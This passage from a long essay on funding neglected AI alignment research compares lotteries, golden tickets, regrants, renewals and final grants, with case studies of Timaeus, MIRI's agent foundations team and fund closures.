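Publication counts can also miss whether the idea behind a small bet gets pursued. A researcher who is refused a grant may publish just as much but drop the idea she applied with. When Vingre and colleagues asked unsuccessful 1000 Ideas applicants what they would do next, 37% said they would not pursue the idea further, and 33% had reapplied with it or planned to. Most of the others said they would look for money elsewhere, in some cases by making the idea smaller or less novel.

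The Austrian results are for the whole program, including its money, anonymous review and lottery. On average, winning did not clearly raise citations, but it raised the mix-of-fields measure by 0.027, about a sixth of a standard deviation, compared with unsuccessful applicants. Recipients reported €47.5 million in follow-on funding, nearly three times the €16.3 million the FWF had spent, but there is no comparable figure for unsuccessful applicants.

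Citations to papers by 1000 Ideas winners also varied more than citations to papers by researchers with ordinary FWF grants (standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.5). The evaluators take this as a sign of riskier research. But citations to papers by unsuccessful 1000 Ideas applicants varied almost as much as the winners', so the kind of researcher who applies may explain much of the difference.

About 21% of recipients said that their original approach had failed, while 45% said their project was still running. Excluding those still running, the failure rate was about 38%, which seems healthy for a program meant to fund long shots. Nearly two-thirds of recipients reported useful findings even where their first hypothesis was wrong, but they were judging their own work and may be biased.

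### Why nobody has run the decisive trial

The obvious experiment would assign some proposals to a lottery and others to a normal panel, then count the important discoveries from each, but it would need very many grants. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate. If each application has three investigators and four reviews, researchers can study 300 applicants and 400 reviews but only 10 awards.

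Important discoveries are rare even among those awards. Suppose 5% of normal grants lead to one, and a lottery doubles that to 10%. A trial would need about 1,160 grants, half of them awarded by lottery, to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. The FWF, which makes about 21 awards per call, would need about 54 calls to reach that number, and the Alignment Project, at 60 awards a round, would need about 19 rounds.

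The trial would then have to run for years before the discoveries were made, and experts would have to agree on which ones counted. Some researchers would change careers or find other funding in the meantime. Stafford and colleagues also doubt that results from one funder would apply to another, so they suggest that several funders run trials together.

The British Academy's trial will probably provide the most evidence. About 60% of applicants pass its threshold, so a round with 1,100 applicants puts roughly 660 of them into the draw, more than seven times the number in the New Zealand study. The Academy says it extended the trial partly because its grants last up to two years, which made a three-year trial too short to see the results.

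It is much easier to test whether grants keep a research direction alive than whether they lead to discoveries. If a grant raised a researcher's chance of staying active from 10% to 60%, as in the earlier option value example, a lottery with about 15 winners and 15 losers would probably detect the difference. If it raised the chance only from 30% to 60%, the lottery would need a little over 50 of each. An alignment funder could collect that many over a few rounds and check after two years who was still working on their idea. Other funders would then know whether small grants keep directions alive, which nobody currently knows.

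### No alignment funder appears to have tried it

No alignment funder appears to have awarded grants by lottery. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, so it seldom has a pool of proposals to draw from. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators and donors decide the size of every grant. UK AISI announced 60 Alignment Project awards after expert panels assessed the proposals.

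Alignment funders have the same shortage of reviewing time that leads other funders to use lotteries, but they have dealt with it differently. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give out in grants. According to *FAR.AI Grant Program*, it had too little capacity to evaluate applicants and considered only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, though it planned to open public calls. Nominations save time, and the experts probably know who is good, but this method excludes anyone whose work those experts dismiss, which a lottery would avoid.

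The Alignment Project would have been a good place to try a lottery. UK AISI could have funded the panel's top 40 of the 101 shortlisted proposals and drawn the other 20 at random from the remaining 61, giving each of those about a one-in-three chance. Research sponsors had already helped improve all of them.

### Small pools, weak proposals and the threshold

Most alignment funds are smaller than that, and a lottery in a small pool can easily leave a disfavored direction with no funding. Suppose eight proposals pass the threshold, one comes from a disfavored direction, and the fund can afford three. The disfavored proposal has a 62.5% chance of getting nothing. If the direction has only three researchers, the fund would do better to read their work carefully and decide whether to support it.

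With a larger pool, the funder can hold a separate draw for disfavored proposals. In the 100-proposal example, it could reserve two of the 15 awards for the six disfavored proposals, so that two would win every time. In the full draw, an average of 2.25 would win, with a 5% chance that none would. The funder has to decide in advance which research directions count as disfavored, or applicants will describe ordinary projects as neglected ones to get better odds.

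A more common worry is that lotteries increase the risk of funding low-quality projects, as 46% of recipients and 51% of unsuccessful applicants said in the Austrian surveys. This worry is justified whenever the panel's ranking predicts quality better than chance. If the panel's top 15 proposals are worth 20% more on average than the whole group of 40, drawing 15 at random from all 40 loses, on average, a sixth of the value of funding the top 15. Funding the clearly strongest proposals outright would preserve some of that value, and the UK review suggests that panels can recognize them.

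A stricter threshold would also keep out weak proposals, but it may remove the disfavored ones first. In a recent Austrian call, the scientific board passed only 50 to 60 of about 220 applications to the jury for full review. Most of the rest were rejected before a lottery could help them. Reviewers who think agent foundations is hopeless will mark down proposals on it at this stage, so the lottery will exclude the researchers it was meant to help.

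Loosening the threshold has the opposite effect. If the funder in the example admits 60 proposals instead of 40, and the number from disfavored directions doubles to 12, the expected number of disfavored winners rises from 2.25 to 3. But the winning proposals are likely to be somewhat weaker.

It may be better to change the criteria for entering the draw. Leeds used six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the problem was clear, the aims were achievable and the costs were appropriate. A proposal had to pass the first two but could fail one of the others and still enter the draw. An alignment funder could similarly ask whether the applicant understands the problem, whether the next six months of work are feasible, and whether the plan could produce a result that would count against the approach. A reviewer can answer yes to all three questions even if she would never choose that research direction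 herself.

Hiding applicants' names, as the FWF does, is less useful in very small fields. One reviewer said that only seven others could do his kind of work, so people can often work out who wrote a proposal. He had guessed twice and been right once. Applicants would be even easier to identify in a disfavored direction with five researchers.

Winning by lot also carries less weight with other funders, because it shows only that the proposal passed review. A well-known regrantor who backs a project and explains why gives the next donor more information. In Austria, 22% of recipients thought that a lottery reduced the prestige of an award. The FWF protects lottery winners by not revealing how each winner was selected, but this works partly by making the directly chosen winners look less exceptional.

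Despite these doubts, 81% of recipients and 57% of unsuccessful applicants considered a lottery acceptable for 1000 Ideas. They were more skeptical about using one for larger grants. The FWF intends to keep the program separate and to keep the option of a draw. Any improvements will depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure an award for one proposal, whatever the rest of the panel thinks. Like a regrantor's budget, it lets one person fund a proposal regardless of a committee's average score, but the reviewer chooses from an open pool of applicants and can support only one of them.

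Suppose the funder in the example has five reviewers. It awards ten grants by ranking and gives each reviewer a ticket to award one of the other five. If it instead drew those five by lot from the remaining 30 proposals, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of the six disfavored proposals would win. Tickets would give the same chance if each reviewer independently had about a 21% chance of choosing a disfavored proposal. If one reviewer is a committed supporter of agent foundations, a suitable proposal is practically certain to win a ticket. If no reviewer likes any of the six, tickets won't fund them, but the draw still has a 70% chance of funding at least one.

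Tickets have other advantages for small bets. The reviewer will presumably choose the best of the disfavored proposals, whereas a lottery is as likely to pick the worst. The same reviewer can use next year's ticket to renew the project, which avoids the 5% problem. If the funder allows it, the reviewer can also use a ticket to fund a proposal that fell below the threshold.

The FWF has a much weaker version of this. A jury member may volunteer to review an application that the scientific board scored low and may ask the jury to discuss it, but must still persuade the other members to fund it.

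A ticket gives one reviewer's taste and friendships a lot of influence. The reviewer could use it on a former student, or on a safe project that narrowly missed the cut. The funder could limit this by asking for a short public explanation and banning tickets for close collaborators, but in a research direction with five researchers, almost everyone who understands the work is a collaborator. Tickets also provide no fair comparison group, so the funder learns less about whether its grants work. No trial appears to have compared tickets with a lottery.

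Before the next round, a funder can find out whether tickets or a draw would suit its panel by showing each reviewer last year's rejected proposals and asking which one they would have funded on their own authority. If several reviewers name a disfavored project, the funder should give the reviewers tickets. If nobody does, it needs either a draw or different reviewers. *Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, suggests a related test, a "shadow panel" of different reviewers who score the same applications without affecting the decision.

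## Renewing, enlarging or ending a bet

A grant for theoretical work often runs out before the work has produced anything an outsider could judge. The funder can then renew the grant at the same size, enlarge it, help the researchers move to a larger funder, or end the bet, preferably with a final grant that pays them to write up and archive their findings. These decisions are easier if both sides agreed on the terms before the first payment.

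### Patience with early failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques it led to. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the evidence had come too late.

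*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether more patient funding leads to more work of this kind. It compared scientists on ordinary NIH grants with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a project defined in advance, and was hard to renew after a failure. HHMI appointed people for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them drop projects that weren't working.

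HHMI's investigators thought that their first review was fairly lax and that reviewers mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain payoffs. Azoulay and colleagues confirmed that performance mattered much more at the second review. When HHMI ended an appointment, it kept paying for two more years so that the scientist could look for other money without closing the lab.

According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), an early version of the study followed 73 HHMI investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. It mainly compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

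HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Their papers' subject keywords were newer and changed more after the appointment.

The study's weakness is that HHMI chose these people. Its selectors may have known about an unpublished result or a talent that doesn't appear in any data, and no weighting can correct for that. Azoulay and colleagues reply that scientists who were simply rising stars would not have flopped more often. But flops rose by about as much as total output, so an HHMI paper was no more likely to flop than before. The rise in top papers is harder to dismiss because it was much larger than the rise in output.

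HHMI investigators may also have had more money, better students and a famous name that attracted citations, so the study can't show how much of their success came from the funder's patience. It is still reasonable evidence that strong scientists don't waste patient funding. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

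A theoretical model by Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the study, also supports patience. In the model, people explore new ideas when they face little penalty for early failure and are rewarded well for long-term success. The funder does best by promising to continue after a bad start, even if stopping would then look sensible. Feedback still matters, because without it people spend too long on ideas that won't work.

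A funder can support a research direction for ten years and still change whom it pays to work on it. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that closed in 2024, concluded in its final report that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than large amounts of funding. But it hired researchers on contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them.

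### Renewing at the same size

Suppose a funder thinks a direction is equally likely to be promising or hopeless. A promising direction has a 30% chance each year of producing a result that outsiders would recognize, and a hopeless one has a 5% chance. After one year with no result, the chance that the direction is promising falls only from 50% to 42%. After three years, it is 29%. A funder who ended every grant after one year without a result would drop 70% of the promising directions.

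The funder therefore needs other evidence, and the best is a change in the researcher's plans. A theorist who can show exactly where a definition fails, and what she will try as a result, has made progress even if she has published nothing. If she describes the same plan in the same words two years in a row, she probably hasn't. Someone outside that research direction should read the work and judge this, since colleagues within it will usually be generous.

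The funder should also check whether the bet is serving its main purpose, which is to keep the research direction available. The funder can ask whether anyone else could now continue the work, whether the notes and code are usable, and whether another funder now supports it. A researcher who had a good year but still hasn't explained her ideas to anyone may need a renewal that includes money for an apprentice.

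The lack of a breakthrough so far is a poor reason to end a bet. If the yearly chance of a reversal is 2%, there is an 82% chance that none comes in ten years, and the funder knew that when it made the bet. But at $150,000 a year, those ten years cost $1.5 million, so the funder has to weigh each renewal against new applications. FHI's final report warns that organizations can lose their mission and keep using resources that something new could use better. As a simple safeguard, a different evaluator can make the case for every second renewal.

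### Timaeus, 2023 to 2026

Timaeus is the best-documented case of a small alignment bet that grew. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of work on developmental interpretability. This approach uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They expected the structure to form in abrupt reorganizations called phase transitions, and wanted to find out whether the approach was viable.

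The proposal had a question the team could answer in six months, which is one of the features a small bet needs. The team said it would look for signs that phase transitions were present or absent, but didn't say how many absences would make it stop.

The table shows the main grants and what the team had to show at the time.

| Date | Money | Research by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $143,200 from four Manifund regrantors | a research plan, a conference and early papers |
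| Late 2023 | about $455,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | little beyond those papers |
| 2024 | $80,680 of a requested $670,000 on Manifund | hidden stages of learning found in small language models |
| 2025 | $1.5 million and $2 million from Coefficient Giving | methods that worked on models with billions of parameters |
| 2026 | a share of Resolution's $160 million | more applications, but no proven effect on how companies train frontier models |

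In 2023, the regrantors were betting mostly on people. According to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, one of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew things about him that other funders didn't. The next grant came too soon for the first to have produced much to justify it. Timaeus later noted that it had mostly or entirely finished its first two papers before it launched in October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $426,000 for Timaeus from its own process and $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the regrants helped him win the larger grant, because other funders could read who had backed the work and why.

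In February 2024, Timaeus reported on its two main uncertainties. It could accurately estimate the theory's central measure of a model's complexity in simple networks of up to 100 million parameters. It had also found stages of learning that ordinary measures of training missed, but these weren't always abrupt, so it stopped expecting every transition to be fast. Funders should hope to see a team working on a young theory test a prediction and correct it publicly, as Timaeus did, though a skeptic could say it loosened the prediction to protect the theory.

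Later that year, in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to apply its methods to safety problems. Only 12% of the money came through Manifund. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who supported the request, said he was impressed by how well the team worked but had not evaluated the theory in depth. He was somewhat skeptical of it because other elegant theories of neural networks had turned out to explain little. He expected the team to notice if the theory was a dead end and move to something else. He also disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's offices.

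The 2025 enlargement had the clearest link to results. During 2024 Timaeus had extended its methods to models with billions of parameters, which removed its main doubt about whether the methods were practical, though it acknowledged that this did not yet show any benefit for safety. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records the $1.5 million as two grants made in January, totaling $1,557,000, and says only that the research could lead to valuable applications in alignment. There seems to be no public account of what prompted the other $2 million.

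Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026, though no single result from Timaeus explains the merger. Resolution's founders expected gains from combining areas of theory, and they said AI systems had become good enough at mathematics and coding to speed up the research. They also said that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, a group that includes Timaeus, had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

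The projects that Timaeus proposed in 2024 turned out very differently from the plan. In August 2026 Hoogland reported on all four:

- The team worked on tests that look inside a model as well as at its answers, but never published the main project, partly because other researchers had taken up some of its key ideas.
- It didn't build the proposed detector for hidden backdoors. Someone else independently completed a similar project, using a closely related tool, and got good results.
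- Work on why training favors simple solutions became the position paper *You Are What You Eat* and led to further research.
- The team never did the project on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training.

At renewal, it is better to ask whether researchers had good reasons for departing from their plan than whether they delivered what they had promised. A funder who looked only at delivery would have dropped Timaeus, which would probably have been a mistake. Hoogland said the team didn't try to complete all four projects because it hadn't received the full amount and because its priorities changed during the research. The shortage of money is only part of the explanation, since other funders, including Coefficient Giving, kept the team running.

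### A 53-fold return?

Manifund (2026) estimated what its $143,000 would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on its whole regranting program.

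Manifund calls the 20% conservative because about half of the founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving describes its grant as support for a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute. It's hard to say how much Coefficient would have given to Timaeus alone.

The calculation also includes the conditional part of the grant, $52 million that Resolution may never receive.

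It also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. If that share were 20%, each of the next three rounds would have cut the 2023 investors' stake by a fifth, leaving them with 51% of it. If the organization's value rose 53-fold, their investment would rise only 27-fold.

| Assumptions | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
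| Timaeus gets credit for 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets credit for 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million counts | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| Timaeus sells 20% of itself each year | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| Only the guaranteed money counts, and Timaeus sells 20% each year | 18-fold | $2.6 million |

With dilution at that rate, the stake would no longer pay for the whole program. An 18-fold return would still be excellent, but these figures hold only if Timaeus would have achieved nothing without the regrants. Richardson, who works at Manifund, thinks Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and that the regrants got it started several months sooner. If Timaeus had an 80% chance of succeeding without them, a fifth of the credit belongs to the regrants, and the 18-fold return falls below four.

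Manifund replies that months matter a great deal. It cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. If that forecast is right, starting an alignment project three months earlier could be very valuable, provided it produces something useful in time.

A more basic problem is that Manifund's return measures money raised. It would still be 53-fold if Resolution spent the $160 million and learned nothing. A startup's later investors pay for a share of expected profits, so a high price is some evidence that the company is worth something. A large grant to a nonprofit is a cost that the funder hopes will lead to good research.

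Manifund also chose Timaeus as an example because it had succeeded, and says it could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. The return on all of that year's regrants, including those to projects that closed, would be more informative. Manifund suggests that donors decide whom to trust partly by whose grants have earned the best returns, but that would favor people who fund work that Coefficient Giving will soon like. A regrantor who kept an unpopular direction alive for ten years would score close to zero until opinion changed.

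The case does support the more modest conclusion that this small bet achieved its purpose. For less than the cost of one researcher for a year, the regrantors helped a team of four begin work that other funders were able to expand within three years.

### Enlarging a bet or passing it on

Timaeus had to establish, in turn, whether anyone could measure the theory's central quantity in a neural network, whether the measurement would still work in models with billions of parameters, and whether it would make a model safer. By early 2025 it had good answers to the first two questions, and Coefficient Giving's January grants were about 11 times as large as the original regrants.

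A funder and the researchers can agree on an ordered list of questions at the start, and the funder can enlarge the bet when the researchers answer the next one. The new grant should be large enough to answer the question after that. The work doesn't need to have benefited alignment yet, which may take years, but publishing more papers isn't enough.

The funder should also ask what is holding the work back. In February 2024 Timaeus said its bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects, though it also wanted more money and computing power. In agent foundations, the bottleneck may be a missing idea. Tripling a grant won't help much in either case unless the money can attract the right people.

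Most small funders can't pay to enlarge a project themselves, so they have to pass it to a larger funder. They can make this easier by publishing why they made the grant and what they learned from it, including their doubts. Gleave's comment would have helped another funder more than an unqualified endorsement, because it showed which part of the case still needed checking.

The small funder shouldn't end its support before the new money arrives. When Timaeus asked for $670,000, it expected its funding to last until January 1, 2025, and Coefficient's award is dated that same month. Timaeus had other grants to rely on, but a team with one small funder could easily have broken up while waiting. Agreeing to pay for three extra months if a larger application is pending would cost $37,500 for a researcher on $150,000 a year.

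A commenter on Manifund's post suggested that the larger funder repay the smaller one. If a project got $50,000 from a small fund and later won $500,000 from Coefficient, $50,000 of the second grant would go back to the small fund. The commenter wanted small funders to back projects that Coefficient would probably support anyway, because small funders can pay sooner. That makes sense for popular work, but it would draw small funders away from disfavored directions, which larger funders are least likely to take over.

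### MIRI and agent foundations

For years, MIRI was the main organization working on agent foundations. According to its 2024 strategy update, it was supporting this work on a smaller scale by 2021. Someone at MIRI justified its research in much the same way as one would justify a small bet: none of the approaches looked promising enough to focus on, but they were worth funding because alignment was so important and nobody knew how to make progress.

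Early in 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. It had become more pessimistic that anyone could solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI still said it was supporting several technical research programs. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

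A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI ended the year with about two years of reserves. No one had refuted agent foundations either. MIRI was pessimistic about all of technical alignment, so even an excellent year of research might not have kept the team going. A research direction can lose its funding because its host organization changes strategy, and researchers can do very little to prevent that.

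The change took time away from research both before and after the team left. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant applications and a job search then took more. In August he still had no funding but had mostly gone back to research anyway. If a researcher paid $150,000 a year loses six months this way, the research direction loses $75,000 worth of work.

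Research in this direction continued. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it in its 2025 round, and it is among Resolution's interests. The list of posts by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the people behind the first Timaeus proposal, shows announcements of further theory meetings, including one on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025. MIRI's 2026 team page still listed Sam Eisenstat, who does related work, under research. It is harder to find out what happened to the less prominent members of the team.

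The results also remained in use after the team left. Garrabrant and Demski had published *Embedded Agency*, a series explaining the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, so other researchers could still build on the work. One employee of MIRI (2025), giving a personal opinion, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and thought many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, though an employee is not a neutral judge.

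MIRI and Timaeus are too different for a fair comparison. Agent foundations had a decade of writing, several well-known researchers and sympathetic evaluators at another fund. That probably explains why it survived an exit that would have ended a research direction with two unknown researchers and only private notes.

### Ending with a final grant

A funder has good reason to end a bet if the researchers get the result they had agreed would count against the approach, or if the only capable people have left and nobody wants to replace them. It can also stop if others could now rebuild the direction quickly, if no useful evidence could arrive in time, or if it needs the money for something better. Unless the approach has been clearly refuted, the direction might still matter later, so the funder should pay to wind the work down properly.

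A final grant pays for a few months in which the researcher writes up the open problems, the failed attempts and the reasons they failed. She also gets the code working, stores everything somewhere public, and names people willing to answer questions. The funder has to pay for this separately, because someone whose income is about to stop will sensibly spend her last weeks looking for a job.

The earlier option value example gives a rough value for the write-up. Suppose h is 2% a year, G is $30 million, and a good archive raises the share of the gain that a new team could capture from 50% to 60%. The archive is then worth 2% × $30 million × 0.1, or $60,000, for each year it stays useful. Three months' pay at $150,000 a year is $37,500, so the archive would pay for itself in less than eight months.

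A new team could learn from Hoogland's report on the four projects that someone else had already succeeded at backdoor detection and that nobody at Timaeus had done the jailbreaking project. But he posted the report more than a year after the funded work had stopped, and he might never have written it if Timaeus had been less successful.

Written records preserve only part of a research direction. In FHI's final report, one member doubted that anyone could recreate the institute from its structure or procedures, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. FHI's ideas lasted partly because former members took them to new organizations. A final grant could therefore also pay for a month of teaching, or for the researcher to spend a few days a year answering questions about the work after she starts her next job.

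### Terms to agree at the start

Suppose a funder gives $300,000 over two years to a theorist working on agent foundations. The agreement needs only a page or two.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before payment | The theorist names the question she hopes to answer, a result that would justify more money and a result that would count against the approach. |
| Month 12 | Two outside readers, at least one of them a skeptic, comment on the work. Her funding does not depend on what they say. |
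| Month 18 | The funder decides whether to renew, enlarge, pass on or end the bet, and gives its reasons in writing. |
| Month 24 | The new grant begins, or a three-month final grant does. |

The comments at month 12 give her the feedback that Manso's model calls for, without threatening her income. The decision at month 18 leaves her six months to find other work or funding. HHMI's two years of extra pay would be too expensive for a small bet, but six months' notice costs nothing beyond the original grant, and the final grant adds 12.5% to that amount.

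The grantee should be free to change her question, as long as she explains why at the time. Otherwise, under the agreement, the funder would penalize the kind of change Timaeus made in 2024. The funder should keep the original question so that readers can see what changed and judge whether the reasons were good.

The agreement should also require the funder to honor the notice period and pay the final grant even if its staff leave or its strategy shifts, as MIRI's did. The funder can set that money aside on the first day. A funder that has ten such grants and expects half to end would need $187,500, a little over 6% of the $3 million it had committed.

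A funder bound by these promises couldn't respond to events as quickly as ARIA did. That matters less for a small bet, because stopping a $300,000 grant halfway would save at most $150,000. The possibility of being stopped would also give the theorist less reason to try anything that might fail in its first year.

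## Dividing a budget among instruments and checking the result

Suppose a funder has $5 million a year for disfavored directions and pays its staff from other money. It could divide the budget like this:

| Use | Total | Awards | Chance that each direction stays active | Directions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grants | $1.5 million | 15 of $100,000 | 60% | 9 |
| Regrantors | $0.75 million | 5 budgets of $150,000 | 75% | 3.75 |
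| Call for proposals | $1.2 million | 4 of $300,000 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Lottery | $0.25 million | 5 of $50,000 | 20% | 1 |
| Follow-on grants | $1.3 million | held in reserve | | |

The chances come from the earlier invented example for the minimum viable grant. If each regrantor backs one project and every award goes to a different direction, about 17 directions survive on $3.7 million. In a field of about 70 directions, it is optimistic to assume that no two awards go to the same one.

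On the same assumptions, the funder could spend the $3.7 million on 37 small grants and keep 22 directions alive, five more than under the plan. But the same staff would choose all 37, and a direction they thought hopeless would get nothing. Regrantors, outside reviewers and a lottery each give such a direction another chance, which matters more when the funder doubts its own ranking. The funder may also not gain the five extra directions, because it would probably run out of directions with capable leaders before making 37 grants.

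At $15,000 each, the average at Manifund, the five regrantors would make 50 grants, each paying a researcher for about five weeks. To make sure they also fund larger projects, the funder could require each regrantor to make at least one grant of $100,000.

The lottery is the weakest part of the plan. A $50,000 award lasts four months at $150,000 a year, so it makes sense only as a trial for people without a track record, and only if the reserve has money for those who do well.

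A focused research organization doesn't fit this budget. Even one costing $20 million over seven years would take $2.9 million a year, more than half the budget, and the funder couldn't easily withdraw. The funder could still pay for a workshop on whether a research direction needs such an organization.

### The instruments compared

The figures below come from the programs described in earlier sections, so other funders may be faster or more generous.

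| Instrument | Usual size | Speed | Duration | Who must be convinced | Directions it suits | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grant | $10,000–150,000 | one to two months | 3–12 months | one or two fund managers | those with lone researchers or new teams | income stops between grants |
| Regrant | about $15,000 | under a week once recommended | weeks to months | one regrantor | those a regrantor already knows | too small to support anyone |
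| Speculation grant | varies widely | about a month | until the next main round | one Speculator | those with a team that can't wait | Speculators back what the round will like |
| S-Process round | about $550,000 | six to eight months | varies | one recommender with enough money | those that divide opinion | evaluators share the same tastes |
| Call for proposals | about $600,000 | several months | 6–24 months | first-stage readers, then a panel | those with problems outsiders can start on | newcomers leave when the money ends |
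| Focused research organization | $20–50 million | six months or more of planning | 3–7 years | an anchor donor | those with an engineering bottleneck | the team scatters afterwards |
| Lottery | about €150,000 | depends on the review before the draw | up to two years | reviewers who set the threshold | those that reviewers find sound but unexciting | the threshold excludes them |
| Follow-on grant | from the original size to many times more | fast if agreed in advance | one to two years | the first funder or a larger one | those that have answered a first question | it arrives after people have left |

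Someone about to run out of money can need a grant quickly more than they need a large one. An applicant who missed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's deadline of April 22, 2026 had to wait for a later main round but could still get a speculation grant. A funder with a $5 million budget could offer something similar by letting one staff member spend up to $50,000 from the reserve between rounds.

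### A successful grantee asks for $2 million

Little comes up for renewal in the first year, so the funder should carry the reserve over. It then has $2.6 million for follow-on grants in the second year. About 14 directions from the small grants, regrants and lottery will need renewing. At $100,000 each, that costs $1.4 million and leaves $1.2 million.

A two-person team with good results now asks for $2 million over two years. The funder could pay the first $1 million, but that would leave only $200,000 for everything else and commit the funder to another $1 million the next year. The same $1 million would pay for ten small grants, enough to continue work in six research directions.

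The funder would do better to pay $500,000 for the first six months at the new size and help the team apply to larger funders during that time. It could make part of this a matching pledge, as long as the rate is generous. At 3 to 1, one of the rates the Survival and Flourishing Fund has used, the team would have to raise only $50,000 to claim $150,000.

If every larger funder refuses, the team should probably continue at about $300,000 a year. That will disappoint people who have earned more, and some may leave. Before making its first grant, the funder should ask larger funders what results would persuade them to take over, so that refusal is less likely.

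### Another funder leaves

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, as did the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the grantmaking adviser Longview Philanthropy. Both planned a last round of grants late that year.

The closures also delayed grants from Giving What We Can's fund for reducing catastrophic risks, which had relied on those two funds since 2023 to choose its grants. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its staff approached eight possible replacements to evaluate, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready. Much or all of the money donated from October onward will therefore be held until Giving What We Can finishes more evaluations in early 2027.

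According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers passed pending applications to Lightcone Commons only if the applicants had agreed. Every funder should ask for that permission on its application form, since asking is easy and could save an applicant months.

Suppose six of the $5 million funder's grantees each receive $75,000 a year from another fund, which then closes. Replacing that income for six months costs $225,000. Adding the $500,000 for the successful team brings the total to $725,000, which the $1.2 million covers.

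The bridging money has to arrive before the old money runs out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used US tax records to follow people in university labs whose main NIH grant was up for renewal. Every lab won its renewal, but more than a fifth of the renewals came over 30 days late. In labs with only one such grant, a delay made workers 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely to have no US job afterwards. The increase was 6 points for graduate students and postdocs, and there was no effect for faculty.

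Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that the damage happens early. One lab head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had started another job by the time the money arrived. Most people stayed, so a short gap won't usually end a research direction. But independent alignment researchers are more like postdocs than tenured professors, and losing one would badly hurt a direction that has only two.

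The plan runs short of money in the third year even if nobody else leaves. By then the funder has two years' worth of survivors to renew, and the first awards from the call are ending as well. On the same assumptions, about 26 directions would need $2.6 million, but the reserve would hold about $1.8 million. The funder would have to cut its new small grants from 15 to about seven, or end more bets. Anyone planning such a portfolio should decide early what share of each year's money to keep for new people.

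### Is each direction still alive?

A funder would learn most of what it needs to know from four figures, updated every six months: how many people are working on a direction, how many months of funding they have, how many independent funders support them, and how long a new team would need to restart the work.

Public estimates of the number of researchers are too rough to track small changes. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that one to ten people work full-time on tiling agents, the study of how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. A fall from five researchers to two would severely damage the direction, but the published range might not change. The funder should instead keep a list of the researchers' names and note which of them could train someone else.

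It also helps to compare the list with the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. A direction that had five researchers in both years lost half its share of the field, so a newcomer is less likely to come across it. The total is uncertain, since the shallow review estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone.

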